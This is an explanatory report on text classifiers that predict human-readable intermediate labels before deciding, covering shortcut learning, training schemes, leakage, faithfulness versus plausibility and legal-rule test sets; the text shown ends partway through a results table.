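# Text classifiers that predict reasons before they decide: interpretability, faithfulness and reliance on shortcuts

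## Text classifiers, shortcuts and the idea of predicting reasons first

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. Text classifiers filter spam, sort news articles by topic, grade the sentiment of product reviews and flag abusive comments for moderators. Most go straight from the text to the category. A smaller group first predicts a short list of properties that a person could check against the text, such as "contains a threat", and then computes the decision from that list alone. The people who build these models want to see why a model decided as it did, and many also hope the extra step will make it decide for reasons a person would accept.

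The research literature mostly calls these properties "concepts". This report uses the plainer term *intermediate label* for any human-readable property that a model predicts before it decides.

### End-to-end training and its accidents

Developers usually start from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. They collect examples, each a text $x_i$ with its correct category $y_i$, and adjust the network until its outputs match the categories. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, write the standard objective as an average over the $n$ examples:

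$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct category. *End-to-end* training uses this one penalty to adjust every step between the text and the decision. The network turns the text into long vectors of numbers. Training selects only for a lower average loss, so the individual numbers don't have to represent anything a person could name.

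The formula does not separate reasons from coincidences. If restaurant reviews that mention food happen to be mostly positive, then using "mentions food" as a feature lowers the average loss, and the model will tend to learn it. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a reason for it, and that fails when the data change. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a review that calls a Thai steak "overdressed and underwhelming", which the model labels positive. The words "Thai steak" never occurred in the training examples, so the shortcut must depend on the topic of food rather than on those words. The paper also measures the effect of mentioning music in film reviews. For positive and negative reviews separately, it subtracts a model's accuracy on reviews that do not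 mention music from its accuracy on reviews that do. It then subtracts the difference for negative reviews from the difference for positive ones. A model without this shortcut would score zero. DistilBERT, a small language model, scored about 12 points after ordinary training on an ordinary dataset.

Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three ways that shortcuts get into training data. The category may change the text, as when an archive adds the word "flagged" to every removed comment. A common cause may produce both the category and a feature of the text, as when a football final brings a site more abuse and more mentions of the two clubs. Or the way people collect the data may create the link between the two. If a team looks for toxic examples by searching for the names of ethnic groups, group names and toxicity will occur together far more often in its dataset than on the site.

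Experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that classifiers miss the real signal because of the training objective, not because the network is too weak to find it. They trained a single layer on top of a frozen language model twice, once with the formula above and once with an added penalty on features whose predictive value varied between two halves of the training data. When they reversed the shortcut in the test data, the standard version scored lower in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data that resembled the training set, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points higher, so a developer who checks only such data will prefer the model with the shortcut.

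### One shortcut, measured

Word overlap is among the best-documented shortcuts in text classification. It turns up in natural language inference, a task in which the classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. MNLI is a large and widely used dataset for the task. Two sentences can share every word without either entailing the other, as with "The lawyer thanked the senator" and "The senator thanked the lawyer".

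*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) introduces an automated procedure that finds such patterns and then tests whether a model uses them. A large language model looks at training examples without their categories and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. A statistical filter keeps a pattern only if it is associated with a category and the association holds on a second portion of the data. In the most important step, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences, and a different language model checks that relation. The researchers then measure how much the classifier's probabilities change.

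The pattern "premise and hypothesis share more than two words" holds for 88.5 percent of the entailment examples. Removing it lowered the predicted probability of entailment by 15.0 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2 over three training runs. Stricter versions of the pattern had somewhat smaller effects. The drop was 13.2 points for pairs that share more than half their words, and 11.4 points for pairs in which shared words make up over 40 percent of the distinct words. The effect passed the test in every run for both classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, which are small language models by present standards.

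Word overlap is only a weak clue to entailment. In a sample with equal numbers of the three categories, 39 percent of pairs with more than two shared words are entailments, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Yet BERT relied heavily on overlap. On HANS, a test set made to expose this habit, it correctly classified only 9.5 percent of the pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it. RoBERTa classified 80.5 percent of the same pairs correctly, so reliance on the shortcut varies considerably between models.

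The 15 points are best read as an upper bound on what overlap alone contributes, which is how Ravuru and Srivastava treat them. A rewrite that breaks up the overlap changes other things too, and the procedure often removes several patterns at once. In a human check of 50 rewritten pairs, 5 no longer clearly kept their original relation, mostly because an entailment or a contradiction had drifted towards "leaves it open". When an entailment drifts that way, the classifier is right to give entailment a lower probability. Errors at that rate could explain some of the drop, but hardly all of it.

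The same procedure has also been applied to CivilComments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity ratings. Rewrites that removed the names of ethnic, religious or racial groups lowered BERT's predicted probability of "toxic" by about 52 points, though they again often removed other patterns too. Rewrites that removed words like "idiot" and "stupid" lowered it by about 67 points. The procedure classes both features as shortcuts, but most people would class only the group names that way, because naming a group isn't offensive, while calling someone an idiot is at least close to what "toxic" means. Statistics can show that a classifier relies on a feature, but whether the feature is a reason depends on what the task is supposed to be.

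### Deciding from named labels

A bottleneck classifier puts a list of intermediate labels between the text and the decision. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its present name and notation. With $x$ for the text, $\hat c$ for the predicted labels and $\hat y$ for the decision:

$$x \;\longrightarrow\; \hat c = g(x) \;\longrightarrow\; \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

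The function $g$, the *label detector*, turns the text into $k$ numbers, one for each label on the list. The function $f$, the *decision layer*, is often just a weighted sum. It receives only those $k$ numbers, a restriction called the bottleneck, so the text can affect the decision only by changing a predicted label.

Take a comment moderator with three labels, "insult", "threat" and "names a group", and a final decision between "toxic" and "not toxic". Suppose someone posts: "You lot from Norwick should keep quiet before somebody makes you." The label detector returns 0.2 for insult, 0.7 for threat and 0.9 for names a group. Suppose also that the decision layer, with weights invented for the purpose, computes

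$$s = -2 + 3\,\hat c_{\text{insult}} + 4\,\hat c_{\text{threat}} + 1\,\hat c_{\text{group}}$$

and calls the comment toxic when $s$ is above zero. Here $s = -2 + 0.6 + 2.8 + 0.9 = 2.3$. The logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns this into a probability of 0.91. The comment is toxic, and the sum shows that the threat label did most of the work. It also shows a developer that this moderator holds the naming of a group against a comment, which she may not want.

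A human moderator then recognises the sentence as a line from a football song and sets the threat label to 0. The decision layer recomputes the score as $-2 + 0.6 + 0 + 0.9 = -0.5$, which gives a probability of 0.38, so the sentence is classified as not toxic. Changing a predicted label by hand and recomputing the decision is called an *intervention*. It shows whether the decision would have been different without the threat label, which cannot be tested in this way with an end-to-end classifier.

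An intervention changes a value inside the model, not a fact in the world. Koh and colleagues stress this difference with a medical example, in which swelling may be an excellent sign of arthritis without causing it. A model can use "swelling" as a label, and correcting that label can improve its diagnosis, even though draining the swelling would not cure the arthritis. An intermediate label therefore has to be informative about the decision, but the design does not require it to be a cause.

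### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example for a bottleneck classifier consists of a text $x^{(i)}$, annotations $c^{(i)}$ that give the true value of each label, and the correct decision $y^{(i)}$. Let $L_{C_j}$ be the loss on label $j$ and $L_Y$ the loss on the decision. Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes.

In *independent* training the two parts never meet until the model is in use:

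$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big)$$

Two teams could work independently, one training the label detector on annotated comments and the other fitting the decision layer to the annotators' own labels. The decision layer then learns what follows from a real insult or threat. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out that the labels keep their human meaning best under this scheme. However, the decision layer learns from true labels and then has to work with predicted ones, which contain mistakes.

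*Sequential* training removes the mismatch. The label detector learns exactly as before. Developers then freeze it, run it over the training texts and fit the decision layer to its output:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big)$$

If the detector often misses veiled threats but rarely misses insults, the decision layer can give the veiled-threat label less weight. The decision is not used to train the detector.

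*Joint* training lets influence run the other way as well. It fits both parts at once to a combined loss:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily label errors count relative to decision errors. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the label term drops out, leaving an end-to-end classifier with a narrow layer in the middle. As $\lambda$ grows very large, fitting the labels takes priority over fitting the decision, and the scheme approaches sequential training.

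An example shows what lies in between. Someone posts a stranger's home address in a comment. The site counts this as toxic, but the comment contains no insult, threat or mention of a group, so all three true labels are 0. Suppose the detector gives 0.1 for insult and 0 for the others. With the weights above, $s = -1.7$, and the moderator wrongly lets the comment through. Raising the insult score to 0.5 would bring $s$ up to $-0.5$. Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The decision loss therefore falls by about 0.89, from 1.87 to 0.97, while the insult loss, before weighting by $\lambda$, rises by about 0.59, from 0.11 to 0.69. At $\lambda = 1$, the false insult score lowers the total loss. It no longer does so once $\lambda$ exceeds roughly 1.5, and at $\lambda = 0.01$ the rise in insult loss adds almost nothing to the total. So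 joint training can make a label's score depart from what its name means wherever that helps the decision. Researchers call the extra information that the label then carries *leakage*.

There is no standard value for $\lambda$. Koh and colleagues searched for the value that gave the best decisions while keeping label accuracy high, and settled on 1 for knee x-rays and 0.01 for photographs of birds. These values are not directly comparable, because the size of each loss depends on the number of labels and on how the loss measures error.

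### Hard and soft labels

The label detector can pass either *soft* or *hard* labels to the decision layer, which is a separate design choice. Soft labels are scores or probabilities, as in the Norwick calculation, and hard labels are yes or no. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes making hard labels by comparing each probability with a threshold, or by picking the most probable option when the labels are mutually exclusive.

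Choosing between soft and hard labels can reverse a decision. Suppose another comment scores 0.4 for insult, 0.3 for threat and 0.9 for "names a group". With soft labels, the sum is $-2 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 1.3$, and the comment is classified as toxic. With hard labels and a threshold of one half, only the group label is 1, so the sum is $-2 + 1 = -1$ and the comment is classified as non-toxic. Neither result is obviously right. The soft version includes weak evidence of an insult and a threat that may well be sound, while the hard version gives a decision that a person can trace to plain statements about the comment.

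Models can pass on soft labels as probabilities between 0 and 1 or as *logits*, the raw scores that the logistic function turns into probabilities. A logit can be any number. In their classification experiments, Koh and colleagues connect the decision layer to logits under sequential and joint training. This makes interventions awkward because there is no obvious logit for "yes", so they use a value near the top or bottom of the label's range in training.

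The meanings of "hard" and "soft" vary between papers, and authors often use one term to describe both a model's labels and its training scheme. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use "hard" for models with yes-or-no labels and independent training, and "soft" for models with probabilities and joint training. In *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), the terms refer only to what the decision layer receives.

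### Labels beside the decision

A model can predict readable labels without being a bottleneck classifier. In *multi-task* training, developers teach one network to predict both the labels and the decision, hoping that learning the labels will improve its internal representation of the text. Koh and colleagues draw this as $c \leftarrow x \rightarrow y$. A multi-task comment moderator could show its user the same screen as before, with threat at 0.7, names a group at 0.9, and the decision "toxic". But if the user sets the threat label to 0, the decision doesn't change, because the network doesn't use the labels to compute it. The labels can therefore all be accurate without having affected the decision.

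In an intermediate case, the decision layer receives both the labels and the text. Intervening on the labels then has some effect on the decision but doesn't fully control it, because the decision layer may still detect a threat from the words after the user deletes the threat label. Any path from the text to the decision that bypasses the labels is a *side channel*.

Methods that search a trained end-to-end classifier for readable properties have much the same limit. An analyst may find that some combination of the network's internal numbers tracks "threat" quite well. But *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) points out that such a property can be a good description of what the network represents even if the final step doesn't use it. The bottleneck's labels have a claim to be reasons because the decision depends on the text only through them.

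### From animals and faces to text

The idea is older than its name and comes from image recognition. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) built a system to recognise animals for which they had no training pictures. It detected attributes such as shape and colour and matched them against a table of 85 attributes for 50 kinds of animal, so a written description could replace photographs. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 detectors for traits such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses" and gave their scores to a final classifier, which judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The labels were the expensive part because each detector needed at least a thousand examples. The team collected over 125,000 confirmed annotations from online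 workers in about a month, for less than 5,000 dollars.

End-to-end neural networks soon overtook these systems in accuracy, and interest in the design faded. Koh and colleagues revived it in 2020 with a simple method for converting a modern network. They resized one layer to have one unit per label and added a loss that ties each unit to its label. They too worked with images, using 10 clinical findings to grade knee x-rays and 112 visible attributes to identify birds.

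Adapting concept bottlenecks to text required some changes. A language model's internal vectors are far longer than any list of labels, and shrinking one of its layers to a handful of units would damage what the model has learned. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) therefore kept the language model's layers at full size and added a small layer after them that maps the model's output to the labels. They also let a label take more than two values, since a restaurant review may praise the food, criticise it or not mention it. Text is also harder to annotate. An annotator can see at a glance whether a bird has a red wing, but may have to read an entire review to fill in one label. Tan and colleagues had ChatGPT suggest further labels and fill in missing values, and they treated its answers as noisy.

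Systems similar to the comment moderator now exist. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) detect hate speech, and replies that counter it, using a list of adjectives that social scientists drew up. A language model scores how well each adjective fits a comment, and a small classifier decides from the scores. Ranjbar and colleagues, who also test their system on toxic comments, give the model no label annotations and let it form its own intermediate dimensions during training. Their loss replaces the label term of the joint loss with terms that keep the dimensions few and distinct. After training, they look for a name for each dimension by inspecting the phrases that activate it. A name found this way describes what the dimension seems to respond to, but training did not constrain the dimension to match that name.

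## What it means to decide for the right reasons

Readable labels make a decision look explained even when they don't explain it. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it reports what actually determined the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to evaluate the two separately, because many papers on language processing had conflated them. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasoning that did not produce the prediction.

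A faithful explanation may still give a bad reason for the decision. Shortcuts raise the separate question of whether the model's reasons are good.

### How the three properties come apart

Suppose an end-to-end comment moderator removes the comment about "you lot from Norwick" because its training data contained a lot of abuse aimed at that club. A separate program, trained to imitate human explanations, adds the note "Removed because it contains a threat". The note doesn't describe anything that happened in the classifier, but most readers will accept it because the comment does sound like a threat. They won't learn that the classifier relied on the club's name, which is a bad reason to remove a comment.

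If the bottleneck moderator scores the comment "Norwick fans arrive at noon, so plan your journey" at 0.2 for insult, 0.2 for threat and 0.9 for "names a group", the weights used earlier give $s = -2 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 0.3$, and the moderator removes the comment. Without the group label, the sum would be $-0.6$ and the comment would stay up. This account is faithful because it is the calculation that produced the decision, but few people would find it convincing, and naming a group is again a bad reason to remove a comment.

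A model can also decide for good reasons when its explanation is useless. An end-to-end moderation model may respond almost entirely to threats, while a faulty explanation tool highlights irrelevant tokens such as commas. A reason can also be bad even if it is both plausible and faithful. A human reviewer who regards any mention of Norwick as a provocation will accept the group label as grounds for removal.

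People can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Testing whether explanations help users doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights would coincide with correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists usefulness separately from plausibility and faithfulness. The reasoning that language models write out before answering can also be unfaithful. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites a series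 of studies in which this text left out factors that had affected the answer.

Researchers often test faithfulness by changing the input. Suppose a comment calls someone both an idiot and a moron, and an explanation highlights only "idiot". If researchers delete everything except that word, the classifier still predicts "toxic", so the highlight seems to have captured the reason. If they delete only that word, the classifier still predicts "toxic" because "moron" remains, so the highlight seems incomplete. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, the general definition of faithfulness leaves choices open, and researchers have to justify those choices by how the explanation will be used. US law, for instance, requires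 a lender who refuses a loan to state the principal reasons, and the form and purpose of that notice narrow the choice of test without fully settling it.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), the usual reference on the quality of reasons, calls a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct. The model is right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned "generalize well and conform to domain experts' knowledge". The paper illustrates the difference with a hospital model meant to help prioritise pneumonia patients. The model learned that asthma lowers the risk of readmission, which was true in the records because hospitals gave patients with asthma better care from the start. The rule would keep predicting well at those hospitals as long as they kept up the extra care, so testing it on more of their records would not expose the problem. A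 doctor would reject the rule at once, because giving these patients lower priority would take away the care that made it true.

Ross and colleagues also built a case in which testing does reveal the wrong reason, though with images rather than text. They added a grey patch to pictures of handwritten digits. Its shade matched the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The network was 99.6 percent accurate in training and 55 percent accurate in the test. When they penalised the network for being sensitive to the patch, test accuracy rose to the level the same network reaches on unaltered pictures. Their text example is less clear-cut, because a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity was 94 percent accurate, yet the influential words for one post included "edu" and "13" as well as "church" and "service".

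A faithful bottleneck classifier can still decide for the wrong reasons. *AnyBottle* (2026) introduces a method for training a bottleneck classifier to match an existing end-to-end model, and warns that if the original relies on a shortcut, a faithful copy may reproduce it rather than expose it.

### The welfare-benefit experiment

To check a model's reasons against the right ones, someone has to know the right ones. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, got round this by inventing the rule himself. He wanted to find out whether neural networks could learn to decide legal cases from past cases alone, and whether they would do so on acceptable grounds. His made-up welfare benefit is for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant must meet all six of these conditions:

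- be of pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions
- be married to the patient
- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than 3,000 pounds in capital
- live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient.

Bench-Capon trained three networks on tables rather than text. The networks had one, two and three hidden layers, which are the layers of units between input and output. Each of the 2,400 rows described one applicant with 64 values, of which 12 were relevant to the benefit and 52 were not. Half of the applicants met every condition. The other half consisted of six groups of 200, one for each condition. Everyone in a group failed that group's condition, and a program filled in their other values at random.

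The networks decided 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 percent of 2,000 new cases correctly. To test how their answers depended on age, Bench-Capon built cases that met the other five conditions and varied the age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for men and for women. The networks with one and two hidden layers approved applicants of almost any age. The network with three hidden layers, the least accurate of the three, did respond to age, but it approved people who were far too young and put the qualifying ages for men and women 15 years apart instead of 5. All three networks behaved as if every applicant met the distance condition.

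A network can miss two of six conditions and still be right almost 99 percent of the time because applicants who fail one condition usually fail another as well. Bench-Capon's calculation assumes that random values break any given condition half the time. Take a program that checks $k$ of the six conditions and assumes that the applicant meets the rest. It can only go wrong on the $200(6-k)$ applicants whose group was built around an unchecked condition, and each check has an even chance of catching them anyway:

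$$\text{missed cases} = 200\,(6-k)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k}$$

A program that checks one condition makes 500 mistakes. Checking two reduces that to 200, three to 75 and four to 25. With four conditions, it decides 2,375 of the 2,400 cases correctly, or about 99 percent, including all 1,200 eligible applicants.

Bench-Capon next retrained the networks on cases in which every ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. The largest network never learned this version properly. The other two scored 99.25 and 99.00 percent on the original kind of test, almost exactly as before, but their reasons were much better. They now approved women from 45 and men from 50, 15 years too early but with the correct gap between the sexes. Distance also affected their decisions, although the turning point was about 40 miles. None of this would have been visible from the accuracy, and Bench-Capon concluded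 that "the level of performance is no proof that the rationale is sound".

### Test sets for a single reason

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and turned Bench-Capon's way of probing the networks into a general method. To check whether a network has learned a condition $C_j$, they build a *dedicated test set* in which every applicant meets all the other conditions. The values that $C_j$ depends on vary over their full range. For every case $x$ in the set, therefore,

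$$\text{Eligible}(x) \iff C_j(x)$$

and a network can do well only if it has learned that condition. They built one such set for age and sex and another for distance and type of patient, with 40,000 cases each, and repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of the networks with one hidden layer from *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*. "Mixed" means ineligible applicants may fail several conditions, as in Bench-Capon's first experiment, and "single-failure" means they fail exactly one.

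| Training cases | Mixed test | Single-failure test | Age and sex only | Distance and patient type only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| 50,000 mixed | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

The network in the top row did very well on the mixed test but poorly on the distance and age sets. It scored 50.05 percent on the distance set, where approving everyone would score 50, and 52.14 percent on the age set, where refusing everyone would score 57.5. Larger networks given the same training did no better. The network also hadn't fully learned the other four conditions. A program that applied those four perfectly and ignored distance and age would score 83.3 percent on the single-failure test, about 11 points more than the network did.

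The choice of training cases mattered more than their number. A network trained on 2,400 single-failure cases reached about 86 percent on both dedicated sets, while one trained on more than twenty times as many mixed cases reached only 60 and 64 percent. The mixed test ranks these two networks the wrong way round, giving the first 96.13 percent and the second 99.80. Part of the reason is that Bench-Capon was too cautious in putting the figure at one half. In the version that Steging and colleagues specify, random values satisfy the contribution condition in only 6 of 32 combinations and the capital condition about 30 percent of the time. A network that applied those two conditions, along with marriage and residence, but ignored age and distance altogether would make only about 6 mistakes in 2,400 mixed cases, so it would still score 99.8 percent on a mixed test.

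The networks could learn both conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the irrelevant values and the other four conditions, every network scored above 97 percent on the dedicated sets, whichever kind of case it had trained on. The problem also appeared when they moved from an invented benefit to the Dutch rules on when someone must repair the damage they have caused, which they wrote as five conditions on ten yes-or-no facts. Networks trained on 500 cases, covering about 35 percent of all possible ones, scored between 98 and 99 percent on ordinary tests. But on the dedicated set for the condition that the act must be attributable to the person, the largest network scored 91.45 percent. Always answering "yes" would score 87.5 percent, and the network got roughly two thirds of the "no" cases wrong.

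Steging, Renooij and Verheij later studied cases about the right to a fair trial in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*. They built a dedicated set of cases for each of the five issues that determine the verdict, and scored the networks on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The networks reached 99.49 overall, but only 93.09 and 94.94 on the two most complicated issues. When the networks were trained on cases in which a single issue failed, those two scores rose to 98.34 and 99.08.

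Explanation tools can't replace such tests. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied SHAP, a method for estimating how much each input contributes to a model's output, to the welfare networks. For the network trained on 50,000 mixed cases, SHAP gave high importance to distance and type of patient. Those are the correct inputs, but the network combined them wrongly, so it scored only 64.44 percent on the dedicated set. The list of important inputs alone would not have revealed this error.

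Only someone who knows the rule can build a dedicated test set for it. Bench-Capon made the same point about his own analysis, since he could not have told that four conditions were too few without knowing all six. Such test sets are also harder to build for text than for tables. Changing an age in a table leaves everything else as it was, but rewriting a sentence to remove one feature tends to change others, as happened with the rewritten sentence pairs in Ravuru and Srivastava's work. Steging and colleagues used tables even for the fair-trial cases, because legal experts would have had to annotate real judgments by hand to extract the relevant facts.

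### The argument for bottlenecks in five premises

In a text version of the welfare benefit, applicants would write letters, and a label detector would turn each letter into a row of values from which a network could decide. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) describes a similar proposal in legal AI, in which machine learning first assigns "factors" to a case, such as "the plaintiff took security measures", and a second step explains the outcome in terms of those factors.

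The hope that such a model will decide for the right reasons rests on five premises:

1. The decision depends on the text only through the predicted labels.
2. Each predicted label carries only what its name says.
3. The label detector predicts each label from the evidence that makes it true.
4. The list holds the reasons that should decide and no others.
5. The decision layer weighs them as it should.

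If all five premises are true, the model decides for the right reasons and its labels correctly identify them. Premises 1 to 3 concern faithfulness, or whether "married to the patient" accurately describes what determined the output. Premises 4 and 5 concern whether the reasons are good. None of the five concerns plausibility, which the labels get from their readable names whether or not the premises hold. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg warn against trusting a model's explanations just because its design is supposed to make it "inherently interpretable", which they regard as a claim for researchers to verify.

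The architecture guarantees only premise 1, and only if there is no side channel giving the decision layer information beyond the label scores. Without one, two letters with the same scores must get the same answer even if their wording differs, whatever the training scheme and whether the labels are hard or soft. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe an extreme case in which a single extra number contains the whole answer and a perfectly readable decision layer passes it on. They measure a model's dependence on its side channel by running the model twice, once as usual and once with the side channel fixed at a value unrelated to the input. The more often the two decisions agree, the less the model depends on the side channel. A bottleneck classifier without a side channel would score 100 percent by construction.

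The guarantee covers the numbers that pass through the bottleneck, but it doesn't ensure that their names are accurate. Premise 2 rules out leakage, such as a "married to the patient" score that is slightly lower for married applicants with a lot of capital. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, discuss a related problem with networks made of named modules. A diagram of the modules describes the computation exactly, but it misleads people if a module doesn't do what its name suggests. They argue that an explanation must also fit the behaviour that people will infer from it.

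Premise 3 is about where a score comes from. A detector might mark applicants as married whenever they share a surname with the patient. The label would be right for most letters, and its score need not contain any hidden information about capital. But sharing a surname isn't the same as being married, so the detector will fail on couples who kept their own names and on siblings who visit each other.

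Premise 4 concerns the choice of labels, which can be wrong even if the detector works perfectly. If the list omits capital, the decision layer has no proper way to refuse a rich applicant. If the list includes "writes fluent English", the decision layer may learn to use that label from the training data, although it should play no part in the decision. The comment moderator has both faults, since its list lacks a label for posting someone's home address and includes one for naming a group.

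Premise 5 remains even when the labels are accurate and the list contains everything that matters. The welfare networks started from correct, clearly named values and still failed to combine age with sex, or distance with type of patient. A simple decision layer would be easier to inspect, but it may be unable to express the right rule. If there is one hard label for each of the six conditions, a weighted sum is enough:

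$$s = -5.5 + \sum_{j=1}^{6} \hat c_j$$

This is above zero only if all six labels are 1. Now suppose the list replaces the distance condition with two labels, $a$ for "the patient is an in-patient" and $b$ for "lives within 50 miles". Among applicants who meet the other five conditions, the model should approve those for whom $a$ and $b$ are equal and refuse the rest. A weighted sum $w_0 + w_1 a + w_2 b$ would have to be positive when both labels are 0 and when both are 1, and adding those two requirements gives $2w_0 + w_1 + w_2 > 0$. It would also have to be zero or negative when only one label is 1, and adding those two requirements gives $2w_0 + w_1 + w_2 \le 0$. These two inequalities cannot both hold, so this decision layer will get at least one kind of applicant wrong, however many letters its developers collect.

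## Bottleneck text classifiers compared with end-to-end models

A bottleneck classifier may be less accurate than an end-to-end classifier because its decision layer can't express the right rule, it lacks a needed label, or it detects labels poorly. In many published comparisons, the difference is at most a few percentage points on ordinary test data. Some of these results are reliable, but others come from models whose labels already contain part of the answer, so they are poor evidence of how much accuracy a model loses when it decides from the labels' plain meanings.

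### A list of labels written from mistakes

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Text Bottleneck Model, which doesn't need humans to annotate labels. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, writes the labels and detects them in the text. The decision layer is a linear or logistic regression.

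Each label resembles an item on a questionnaire. For product reviews, the label "build quality" consists of a question about what the review says about build quality, a guide to the four permitted answers, and a number for each answer. "Positive" is +1, "negative" is −1, and "uncertain" and "not applicable" are both 0.

The list of labels starts empty, and new labels come from the model's mistakes. Suppose it contains only "food quality" and "atmosphere" so far. One reviewer praises both but finds the menu limited and gives three stars. Another praises both as well as the choice of dishes and gives five. Both reviews score +1 on both labels, so the decision layer has to give them the same rating. The best compromise is four stars, which is one star off for both reviews.

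The program looks for texts like these, which have similar label scores but large errors, and shows up to 20 of them to GPT-4 with the existing list. GPT-4 then proposes a label that would tell them apart, in this case "menu variety". A second prompt fixes vague questions and overlapping answers. The program refits the decision layer and keeps the new label only if the model improves by a set margin on a sample of 100 training texts. It runs for 30 rounds, so a list never has more than 30 labels.

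To score a new text, GPT-4 receives the question and the guide but no worked examples of that label. It first picks out passages that support each possible answer and then chooses one. Take an invented review, modelled on an example from Ludan and colleagues: "We'd send friends here. There was food for everyone, with four generations at the table, but the room was cramped and the bill was far too high." GPT-4 might return +1 for customer recommendation, 0 for food quality, +1 for menu variety, −1 for atmosphere and −1 for value for money. In the original example, recommendation and food quality count most and menu variety counts for less. With invented weights that respect this order, the rating is

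$$\hat y = 3.1 + 0.9(+1) + 0.8(0) + 0.2(+1) + 0.4(-1) + 0.6(-1) = 3.2$$

or about three stars. Anyone can check the sum, and can also see that the rating would have been 4.4 if the reviewer had thought the meal good value.

This transparency is expensive because the number of GPT-4 calls needed to classify each text grows with the number of labels. *ClinStructor* (2025), which introduces a method for turning medical notes into structured features in a single step, criticises the design for this cost and for having been tested on small datasets.

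### Results on twelve datasets

Ludan and colleagues generally trained on 250 texts and tested on another 250. They compared their model with GPT-4 given up to ten examples, and with three models fine-tuned (trained further) on the task's own examples: GPT-3.5 and the much smaller DeBERTa and BERT. The table shows average accuracy for three sentiment datasets, average squared error for three that ask for a rating, and accuracy for the rest.

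| Model | Sentiment, accuracy | Ratings, squared error | Six other tasks, accuracy | Fake news alone, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text Bottleneck Model | 0.896 | 0.671 | 0.745 | 0.755 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.900 | 0.593 | 0.823 | 0.950 |
| GPT-4, up to ten examples | 0.840 | 0.783 | 0.765 | 0.842 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.825 | 0.866 | 0.718 | 0.846 |
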